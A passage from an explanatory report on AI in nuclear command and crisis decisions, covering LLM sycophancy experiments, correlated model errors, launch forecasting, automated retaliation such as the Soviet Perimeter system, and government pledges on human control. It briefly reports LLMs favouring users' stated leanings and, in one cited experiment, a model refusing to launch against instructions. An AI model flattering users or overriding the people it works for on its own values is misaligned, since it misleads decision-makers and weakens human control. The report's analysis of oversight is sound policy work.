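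*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger and more reassuring experiment, in which 1,500 people did tasks such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an LLM. The LLM offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet on average the conversation moved them away from it. Apparently, even biased advice contained enough useful information to change people's minds. This benefit shrank when the researchers made the model more sycophantic. None of the tasks was military, but the result shows that a sycophantic LLM can still broaden someone's view.

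The way people phrase a request also affects how readily a model agrees with them. According to TechTarget, the AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy when users asked questions. When users stated the same idea as a claim, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and the gap grew as they expressed more certainty. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that small open models agreed more when users gave an opinion, but that claiming expertise made little difference. If military systems behave the same way, a president's rank would matter less than whether the staff asked "Why has B moved its launchers?" or wrote "B is preparing to attack; what should we do?"

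In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, Johnson expects flexible leaders who think in probabilities to handle machine advice very differently from leaders committed to a doctrine. A doctrinaire leader could ask for ten explanations and keep only the one that fits the doctrine.

### Several models, one mistake

Consulting several models may not solve the problem, because they may share the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

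Spiro calls the three models a single oracle with noise. If three forecasters' errors have the same typical size and each pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves √((1 + 2*r*)/3) of a single forecaster's typical error. With unrelated errors, this is 58%. With a correlation of 0.77, it is 92%, so adding two more models to the first removes only 8% of the error.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by looking at wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the three best models could produce less variety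 than three mediocre ones.

Suppose A's defence ministry, foreign ministry and intelligence service each use a different company's model, and all three report that B is about to attack. The president may treat the reports as three independent warnings when together they are worth little more than one. Spiro found no sign that AI errors had spread to experienced human forecasters, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. People who form their own view before consulting a model can therefore add an independent judgement that another model may not.

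### Does AI give leaders more time?

AI can give a leader more time to de-escalate, as Messmer hopes, only if the leader keeps the time it saves. Armed forces may instead use that time to do more. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that two weeks into a conflict, commanders work through their target list and start asking how fast staff can generate new targets.

AI can also slow decisions down. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that it produces more material for leaders to check, and that convincing fake videos could force leaders to respond to public anger even after experts had exposed the fakes. Leaders might also have to work out whether a person or a machine was behind an opponent's move. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment in which people were more willing to retaliate for accidental American deaths when the enemy weapon used AI than when a human alone operated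 it. Delay is dangerous if an attack is under way, though it can be useful if it prevents a rash decision.

The opponent's technology also affects how much time leaders have to decide. If B can process warnings in two minutes instead of ten, A gains no time, and A's leaders may feel they have to act sooner, especially if B can also track A's mobile launchers.

### Left of launch

"Left of launch" is planners' term for operations against missiles before they are fired, which fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. These operations include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo by the American army and navy chiefs, who wanted cheaper and more sustainable missile defence. The magazine credits such methods with disrupting North Korean missile tests during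 Barack Obama's presidency, though this is hard to confirm because new missiles often fail anyway.

In 2019 the Trump administration added attacks on missiles before launch to its missile defence policy. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability. A government may sincerely regard destroying a missile on the ground as defence, but the country that owns it will see an attack on its territory.

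Left-of-launch operations need forecasts, and AI companies offer them. The New Republic reports that software from Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78%) were correct. This figure means little unless we know what the software predicted. If a country tests missiles on 20 days a year, someone who forecasts "no launch tomorrow" every day will be right about 95% of the time without ever predicting a launch.

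A forecast of a launch creates pressure to strike first because the chance to stop the missile seems about to disappear. AI that tracks launchers adds to this pressure by making a strike more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of two states with missiles in silos and on submarines, striking first looked better for A only if the chance of an attack by B was above 69%. If AI let A find and destroy B's submarines too, that threshold would fall to 10 in 160, or about 6%. A forecast of 20% would then favour striking instead of waiting.

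B can do this calculation too. If B's leaders believe that A will attack whenever its software predicts a launch, they have a reason to scatter their launchers early or fire before they lose them. But scattering the launchers could raise A's estimate of the chance of a launch. Cyberattacks might cause a similar panic. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine raised fears about the security of nuclear command. A government that found an intruder in its missile network might not know whether the intruder wanted to stop one launch or disable the country's whole ability to retaliate.

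A forecast can also support restraint. Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear escalation. This is the company's own account, but it describes a sensible use of AI. Even a forecast that a launch is likely within two days gives a leader time to call the opponent, ask an ally to mediate or move forces out of danger.

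If the leader strikes instead, the forecast becomes almost impossible to check. A false missile warning is usually obvious within half an hour, when nothing lands. But once A has destroyed B's launchers, they can't fire, whether the forecast was right or wrong. A could attack a country that did not intend to fire and believe its software had prevented a nuclear war.

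## Does deterrence need a human who can still choose?

A state that fears losing its missiles or its leaders to a surprise attack can try to make retaliation automatic. The threat is more believable if the leader cannot back out of it, but a crisis can end safely only if someone is able to correct a mistake or accept an offer. A serious chance of retaliation is usually enough to deter a nuclear attack, so most nuclear states would gain little from removing the leader's choice. The case for automation is stronger for a state that doubts its forces would survive, but that state may also be the least able to automate safely.

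### Schelling on commitment and chance

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. Once the opponent has ignored the threat, the threatener may prefer to do nothing, and the opponent knows this. Schelling explains that the threatener can solve this problem through commitment, arranging matters so that they would have to act. American troops in Europe served this purpose during the Cold War, because a Soviet invasion would have drawn the United States into the war whether or not its leaders still wanted to fight.

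Schelling thought that people should generally threaten that they will act, because saying that they may act admits they still have a choice. But he described an exception, the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener does not fully control the outcome. When nuclear forces are on high alert, a false alarm or a panicking officer could start a war that no leader wants. An opponent therefore has a reason to back down even if they are certain that nobody would choose such a war.

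In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. To make this threat believable, the driver has to risk a crash before the hitchhiker has had time to comply.

He also worked out how large such a risk should be. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 1 to either side and losing it is worth 0. A war would cost the opponent X and the threatener Y. If *q* is the chance that defiance leads to war, the opponent does better by giving in when:

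*q* > 1 / (1 + X)

But the threat may also go off by accident before the opponent can comply. If the chance of this is *a* × *q*, the threatener expects to gain only when:

*q* < 1 / (*a*(1 + Y))

Suppose a war would do each side harm equal to 99 times the value of the dispute, and an accident is half as likely as war after defiance (*a* = 0.5). The threat is then worth making only if the chance of war after defiance (*q*) is between 1% and 2%. A machine that always responded to defiance would raise *q* to 100% and, with the same *a*, the chance of an accident to 50%. Better sensors would lower *a*, and if the machine never fired by mistake, the threatener would lose nothing by making retaliation certain. The case for automation therefore depends heavily on how often the machine would fire when nobody had defied the threat.

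The example also suggests that a threat can work even if it is far from certain to be carried out, although real leaders may not weigh small risks this way. People may well retaliate after a nuclear attack even when retaliation would achieve nothing, so an attacker would be foolish to rely on the survivors' restraint. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, cites research that attributes such retaliation to the desire for revenge.

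Johnson also discusses Schelling's "little black box", an imaginary device that could start a war on any day until the opponent gave in. The more automatic the box is, the less the opponent gains by testing its owner's nerve. Giving in might also be less humiliating if the danger came from a machine rather than a rival's willpower. But nobody could stop the box once it was on, and hackers or false data might set it off. Johnson concludes that the danger outweighs any likely bargaining advantage.

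### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, did nothing until people activated it, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Horowitz writes that most accounts also describe rockets that would transmit the launch order to commanders by radio.

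On this description, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order, but a person still made the decision. Johnson instead calls it an automated retaliatory launch system. Horowitz notes that people disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some of the evidence comes from interviews in 1990 and 1993 with former Soviet officials. Johnson mentions media reports that the system now uses AI, but there seems to be no public evidence confirming them.

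The official in the bunker was a human in the loop but may have had little control. The official would have known that nuclear weapons had exploded and that Moscow was silent, with nobody to consult.

Perimeter waited for explosions, which was an important safeguard. None of the famous false alarms involved explosions, so none would have met its conditions. Perimeter could also have given a living leader more freedom to choose, because a leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it can't have added much to deterrence, because the Soviet government never announced it and the Western public learned about it only in the 1990s.

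### Proposals for an AI dead hand

In 2019 the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could cripple nuclear command before the president had time to respond. Nathan Orlando, who opposes the idea, accepts that the time to decide could shrink to three minutes. According to RTVI, he thinks the main attraction of an AI dead hand is certainty, because retaliatory strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system had failed.

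A government has other ways to protect its ability to retaliate. It can authorise officers to launch if an attack cuts them off from the leader, as Eisenhower did, although an officer might then launch without good reason. It can also put missiles on submarines. The United States already does this, so an American dead hand would mainly protect against losing the president and the communications links, not the missiles.

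An AI system that had to retaliate before enemy missiles landed would also have a harder task than Perimeter, because it would have to work out from warning data whether an attack was real.

A more advanced AI might make a suicidal threat less believable. Schwartz and Horowitz theorize that a computer will carry out such a threat because it gives no weight to the consequences unless somebody programs it to. That is true of a simple rule, but an LLM can acquire values in training that its owner never asked for, as the refusals to launch in Touchent's experiment suggest. A state that wanted its response to be certain would do better with Cold War automation.

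### British reactions to an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their theory on two samples of the British public and a sample of Members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

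In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Members of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The second public survey left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would decide, because a real system might include an override.

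| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Up 12 points | Up | No clear change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No clear change | Down 9 points |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change |

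In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when Putin would decide. But 42% to 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought it easier to justify retreating from one. The effect is also small, about ten of the 117 MPs.

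The public's fear of accidents weakens the case for automation more than Schwartz and Horowitz allow. In the first survey, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points if NATO crossed the line and about 13 if it didn't, so the extra danger hardly depended on what NATO did. Schelling's kind of threat works because the opponent can make itself safer by backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that fear of an accident might persuade the target to back down. That makes sense if Russia would then switch the machine off, but if NATO expected the danger to continue, it would have more reason to try to disable the machine.

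These surveys measure British beliefs about Russia, so they can't show how Russia would behave or how Russian or Chinese leaders would react to an American automated system. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a 2026 article that focuses on Russia, argues that nuclear powers understand deterrence in different ways, which makes misperception more likely. An automated system meant as a warning might look to a rival like preparation for a first strike. The surveys may also be a poor guide to how a British prime minister would decide, because the prime minister would have secret intelligence, advisers and far more to lose than a survey respondent.

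A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the machine exists, a problem the surveys removed. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a state would not want to reveal the software, since an enemy could look for weaknesses in it. States would also be tempted to bluff, because a fictional machine can't go wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

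### Orlando's defence of second thoughts

Orlando makes the opposite case in "Salvific User Error", published in the April–May 2026 issue of Survival. According to RTVI, he draws on Schelling and Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to reconsider, all of which involve people. He thinks that human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that a purely rational approach would end in disaster. In his view, AI could still help with intelligence, data analysis and the reliability of nuclear systems, but should not decide to launch.

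The Cuban missile crisis supports him. Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if an American spy plane was shot down, the United States would bomb the missile site responsible. When Soviet officers shot one down without Moscow's permission, a machine programmed with that plan would have bombed the site. Khrushchev agreed to remove the nuclear missiles from Cuba the day after the plane was shot down.

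Programmers could make a machine wait too, or stop if the opponent withdrew. But they would have to decide in advance what counted as withdrawal, and an opponent who learned the rules could pretend to comply. They would also have to foresee offers such as the secret trade over the missiles in Turkey. An LLM could evaluate an offer nobody had foreseen, but its response would then lack the certainty that was the reason for automating.

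Some of Orlando's other evidence is out of date. He cites AI's failure to pass image CAPTCHAs and GPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning as signs that AI handles new situations badly. Current models handle unfamiliar problems much better. His argument about reconsidering is stronger because it applies even to a brilliant system, which would still be dangerous if nobody could change its instructions after the situation had changed.

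Orlando ends by arguing that attackers may suspect retaliation would be automatic and free of conscience, since nobody can guarantee that every state will obey a ban on automated launches. This suspicion, he argues, would deter them. He compares it to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader's threats are more effective if the leader seems irrational enough to carry them out. Yet he also concludes that giving AI a role in launch decisions would bring nuclear states no security benefit. The two claims are compatible if suspicion alone deters attackers, because a state could then leave the decision with a person and let its opponents wonder. But a nervous opponent might respond to the same suspicion by planning to destroy or hack the system before it could fire.

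### When would automation reduce the total risk?

The figures in this example are invented. A state has a 0.5% chance of suffering a deliberate nuclear attack each year. Automating its retaliation would cut this to 0.3%, because attackers would fear the response more, but the system might also launch by accident.

If the yearly chance of an accidental launch is 0.1%, automation lowers the total yearly risk from 0.5% to about 0.4%. If it is 0.3%, the total rises to about 0.6%. The break-even point is 0.2%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one attack or accidental launch would be 22% without automation, 18% with the safer system and 26% with the more dangerous one.

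The government would find it very hard to tell which system it had. A system with a 0.3% yearly chance of an accident would still have a 74% chance of going a century without one. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.2%, the government would need about 1,500 years without an accident. Engineers could simulate that many years quickly, but the simulations would include only the kinds of failure they had thought of.

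A rival could also copy the system. If the copy added another 0.1% chance of an accidental launch and the chance of a deliberate attack stayed at 0.3%, the total would return to 0.5%, and both states would have given up some human control without reducing the risk.

The sum counts an attack and an accident as equally bad, but they may not be. An accidental launch might involve a single missile, but the state it hit could retaliate with hundreds. The first victims of an accidental launch would be foreigners, so a selfish government might give accidents too little weight.

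### Trust that runs ahead or falls behind

A government would base its decision on what it believed about the system, and Horowitz's 2026 theory describes how that belief can be wrong. In the early "automation bias period", people trust a new technology more than its performance justifies. Disappointments or accidents may then lead to a "trust gap", in which people still distrust the technology even though it has improved. With enough knowledge and experience, their trust should eventually match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

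In the invented example, officials in the first period might believe the chance of an accident was 0.1% when it was really 0.3%. They would install the system and unknowingly raise the total risk from 0.5% to 0.6%. Years later, engineers might have reduced the chance to 0.1%, but officials who remembered an earlier failure might still believe it was 0.3% and so reject a system that could have lowered the total to 0.4%.

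Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating and breech-loading ones. But he adds that a small trust gap might be useful in nuclear warning, as protection against automation bias.

The three periods are a simplified model, and Horowitz accepts that some technologies never go through a period of hype. Calibration also requires experience, which nobody can gain with a system for fighting a nuclear war. AI is improving so quickly that officers may be using a new version by the time they have learned how far to trust the old one.

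### Secure submarines and the fear of a disarming strike

Horowitz expects a state's willingness to take risks with AI to depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. The more certain a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less it gains from a machine meant to make retaliation faster or surer. He thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear functions. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted.

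The invented example shows why. Suppose the same system cuts the chance of a deliberate attack by 40% for every state, as it did when it lowered that chance from 0.5% to 0.3%. The chance might start at only 0.1% for a state with submarines that nobody can find, and at 2% for one that fears a disarming strike.

| State | Total yearly risk without automation | With a 0.1% chance of an accident | With a 0.3% chance of an accident |
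|---|---|---|---|
| Secure submarines | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.36% |
| Original example | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Fear of a disarming strike | 2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Both versions of the system make the state with submarines less safe but the vulnerable state safer, even the version that is three times as likely to launch by accident. So the vulnerable state's leaders could choose automation without being reckless or misunderstanding the technology.

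But the vulnerable state would probably have a higher chance of an accident. If its missiles might not survive an attack, the system would have to fire on warning, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions. The state might also have few satellites and a rival whose missiles could arrive within minutes. With a 1% chance of an accident, its total risk would rise from 2% to 2.2%. Submarines or well-hidden mobile launchers would reduce the danger of attack without adding this risk, but they are expensive and take years to build, while software may look cheap and quick.

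Leaders can lose confidence that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, even if those forces are still safe. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make submarines easy to find, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and a search would need a huge number of sensors. Mobile launchers can move before a strike arrives. But leaders who believed exaggerated claims about AI surveillance might still automate their retaliation.

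The type of government may also matter. Horowitz thinks dictators might welcome a system that could not disobey an order, because they often distrust their own officers. Singer, in AI Frontiers, expected authoritarian leaders to be especially unwilling to hand over power. Both could be right, because a dictator might automate the officers' part in a launch while keeping the decision to launch. That would remove people who might refuse a mad order, and the dictator could still truthfully say that a human was in control.

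Horowitz's theory works best for states that want to deter an attack. It is less reassuring about states that want to use nuclear threats to gain something. Russia has missile submarines and mobile launchers, yet in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario it automates its threat to keep Estonia. They think a leader losing a conventional war might be tempted to do the same. More secure nuclear forces would not remove that temptation, because the leader would be trying to avoid defeat on the battlefield.

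## What have governments promised about human control?

The United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India have stated publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Of these, only the United States, the United Kingdom and France have also promised human control over the work that informs the decision. The other four nuclear-armed states, Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, do not seem to have made a comparable pledge. No government has defined human control or given other states a way to check it, and a government could automate everything except the final order without breaking most of the promises.

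### Informing the decision and making it

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022), in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, made the broadest pledge. They wrote this working paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a decision about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" is the most important word because it covers the work of an officer who judges whether a satellite alarm is credible and a planner who chooses which strike options the president will see.

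The pledge does not mention AI, so it applies both to a neural network and to a Cold War computer with handwritten rules. Its wording is weak because the three governments did not list which actions they considered "critical". In the hypothetical crisis over a strait, the satellite schedule made the opponent look more active than it was, but few officials would have called the schedule critical. The requirement for "involvement" is also easy to meet, since an officer who clicks "confirm" without looking is involved.

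In the same paper, the three governments wrote that their procedures give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. That claim is hard to reconcile with a missile alarm that leaves an American president less than ten minutes, unless the president is willing to wait to see whether the missiles land.

When President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed a narrower principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, as the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) records. The Chinese government's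 summary of the meeting made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The Biden–Xi statement is one sentence in a meeting summary, and it does not mention warning, analysis or advice. Biden left office two months later, but in October 2025, under President Trump, the United States joined France and the United Kingdom in repeating the 2022 pledge. American policy therefore still appears to cover the work that informs a decision. China does not seem to have promised anything beyond human control of the launch decision.

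US Strategic Command would carry out an American nuclear strike. Its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep a human in the loop. This policy is narrower than the 2022 pledge if it means only that the president must approve a launch, but about as broad if people must also approve each step of warning and assessment.

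### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025 that people would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its representative added that AI could improve nuclear command and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. India's promise therefore covers about as much as the Biden–Xi statement.

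Russia made no promise of human control in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its representative called the discussion premature because governments do not share a definition of AI or of human control, and argued that it should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. Russia is right that the lack of shared definitions is a problem, since two governments could make the same promise and mean different things. But that is a reason to write definitions, and Russia did not propose any.

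*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that Pakistan objected to a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). Pakistan said the resolution ignored the dangers of AI elsewhere in nuclear affairs, and the differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose. The first objection is reasonable, because an error in an ordinary intelligence system can reach the president through a briefing.

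Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily say publicly who would launch them. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces, but it also provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow a plan prepared in advance, not that a machine would fire the missiles.

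### What American law requires

The US defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, includes a policy statement that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike a presidential pledge, which a later president can drop, the statute stays in force until Congress changes it. However, the policy mainly protects the human role after the president has decided. It also states what the United States intends without listing systems that the Pentagon may not build.

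Congress has considered a stricter rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. In June 2026 the draft was still a committee recommendation that both chambers had to pass and the president had to sign.

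The committee did not adopt the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. Its draft would let AI find targets, write the strike options and rank them, as long as a person then made the decision. The draft's own ban would also apply only to decisions to launch, so software that held back a launch order when satellites and radar disagreed would probably remain legal.

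The draft's more general rules on autonomous weapons and military AI might do more for human control. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but does not clearly define the phrase. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch to manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. These records could help investigators trace a mistake like the outdated label on the school in Minab, but they might not help anyone notice it in time.

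The committee would also require realistic tests against opponents who adapt, but it would assign them to a Pentagon testing office whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds.

### Why did three governments vote against human control?

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The First Committee had earlier approved the text by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, 2025).

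In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not they include AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their systems would not autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico stressed that it created no new mechanism and would cost nothing. Its preamble quotes the pledge that France and the United Kingdom made in 2022.

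France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that they withheld their support because they thought the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their own pledge to keep people in control.

Their complaint has some basis. The preamble mentions AI's benefits only in connection with disarmament, such as helping to verify that states have reduced their arsenals. It does not mention that AI might reduce false missile warnings, which several specialists expect.

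But this can't be the whole explanation. Australia and Switzerland also wanted the resolution to include more about AI's benefits, yet they voted in favour, while Japan and India raised similar concerns and abstained. The resolution called for human control, not a ban on software, so it would not have stopped anyone from using AI in a warning centre.

RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid the expectations about their conduct that even a non-binding resolution can create. This seems likely, because the 2022 pledge lets each government decide which actions are critical, while the Assembly's demand applies to entire NC3 systems. If the three governments had voted for the resolution and published detailed policies, other states could have asked awkward questions about secret equipment.

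The American government also had a broader objection. It voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, arguing that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links this position to Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. The objection doesn't explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution or abstained on it.

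The three governments therefore seem to accept the principle but not want the General Assembly to interpret it for them. Their votes are poor evidence that they secretly want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Egypt's representative complained that Mexico had given up much of its original text to win the support of the nuclear-armed states, which withheld it anyway.

### The appeals of 2026

The General Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda, but no vote on a successor resolution seems to have been reported by early December. The NPT review conference, where nuclear-armed and other states could have agreed on common wording, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

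On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that the parties warned about AI in early warning systems and in command, control and communications. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said it had still influenced them. But her examples were a British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a French law on compensating victims, neither of which concerns AI.

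### Which functions does each text cover?

In this table, "no" means the text has no specific rule on the function, not that it allows a machine to perform the function unsupervised.

| Text | Launch decision | Warning | Threat assessment | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Yes | If critical | If critical | If critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
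| US defence act for 2025 (law) | Mainly carrying it out | No | No | No |
| India's statement, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| US Senate committee, 2026 (proposal) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Parties to the ban treaty, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The General Assembly's entries are uncertain because its resolution covers NC3 systems without listing their functions. American doctrine counts warning as part of NC3, but the parties to the ban treaty mentioned early warning separately, so another government might claim that the resolution doesn't cover its warning satellites. The resolution probably wouldn't cover an LLM that an intelligence agency uses for general analysis, even if the LLM's output later reached a nuclear briefing.

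### What a promise about the launch decision leaves open

A president with six minutes to decide could order the response at the top of the software's list and still comply with the Biden–Xi statement, India's position and the Senate committee's proposed ban. If an officer glanced at the software's estimate of the danger before passing it on, the government could also claim to have complied with the 2022 pledge.

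Even the Soviet Perimeter system, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, might satisfy a promise of human control. An official in a bunker decided whether to launch, but the machine determined when that official received the authority to do so and much of what they knew.

The statements are also vague about when a person has to decide. A leader could switch on an automatic system at the start of a crisis and claim to have made the decision then. Most people would not call this human control, because the leader might no longer be able to stop the launch. But neither Biden nor Xi said publicly whether permission given in advance would count.

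None of the texts in the table clearly covers a conventional attack on nuclear forces. If state A destroys state B's nuclear launchers with conventional missiles because AI predicted a launch, A has not decided to use a nuclear weapon, but B may still respond with one. The 2022 pledge has the same gap because it concerns decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's general rules on military AI might apply to the software behind such an attack, but the nuclear ban in the same draft would not.

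Even a narrow promise has some value because it rules out a system that fires without anyone's approval. Rivals who agree on little else were able to make it, and a longer list of functions might have prevented any agreement. A year after the Lima meeting, China abstained on a resolution that quoted its joint statement with the United States.

The narrow promise to keep the launch decision in human hands may forbid something that hardly anyone wants to do. If Singer is right that leaders will not surrender their power to a machine, they give up nothing by making it. Governments are far more likely to automate warning, assessment and advice, which most of the promises leave out. People who hear "human control over nuclear weapons" could easily assume that these are included.

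### Could another state verify the promise?

Another state could verify very little of a government's promise of human control. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but a computer running a program that recommends a launch can later run one that orders it. A government could show inspectors harmless software and replace it after they left. It would also be reluctant to show them the real software, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses.

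Watching how a state behaves would not help much in telling whether a human or a machine gave an order. If state B's forces went on alert 40 seconds after state A launched a test missile, A might suspect that a machine had given the order. But a well-trained crew with a checklist could react just as fast, and a programmer could delay a machine's response to match human timing.

The last step, carrying out the order, is the easiest to check. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a missile cannot fire until two officers turn keys that are not connected to any network. They would learn that people carry out the order, but not whether the president or a computer gave it. The promise about informing decisions is the broadest and the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to know whether an officer in the warning centre had really been able to question the estimate on the screen.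 The officer might not know either, since in Tao's experiment most of the people swayed by the reliable AI probably thought they were using their own judgement.

Governments have done little to make their pledges on human control verifiable. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote that they favoured verifiable arms control treaties but offered no way to verify their own pledge on human control. The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states only to volunteer information that would not harm their national security. In October 2025, during the debate on a different nuclear resolution, China opposed uniform transparency standards and argued that each country should choose its own measures.

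A legislature has a better chance of checking its own armed forces, because it can demand secret documents and question officers under oath. An American law could therefore reassure Americans more than a pledge could, but China would still have to trust that Congress was checking properly. Confidence-building measures could reduce this distrust even without proving that a government had kept its word.

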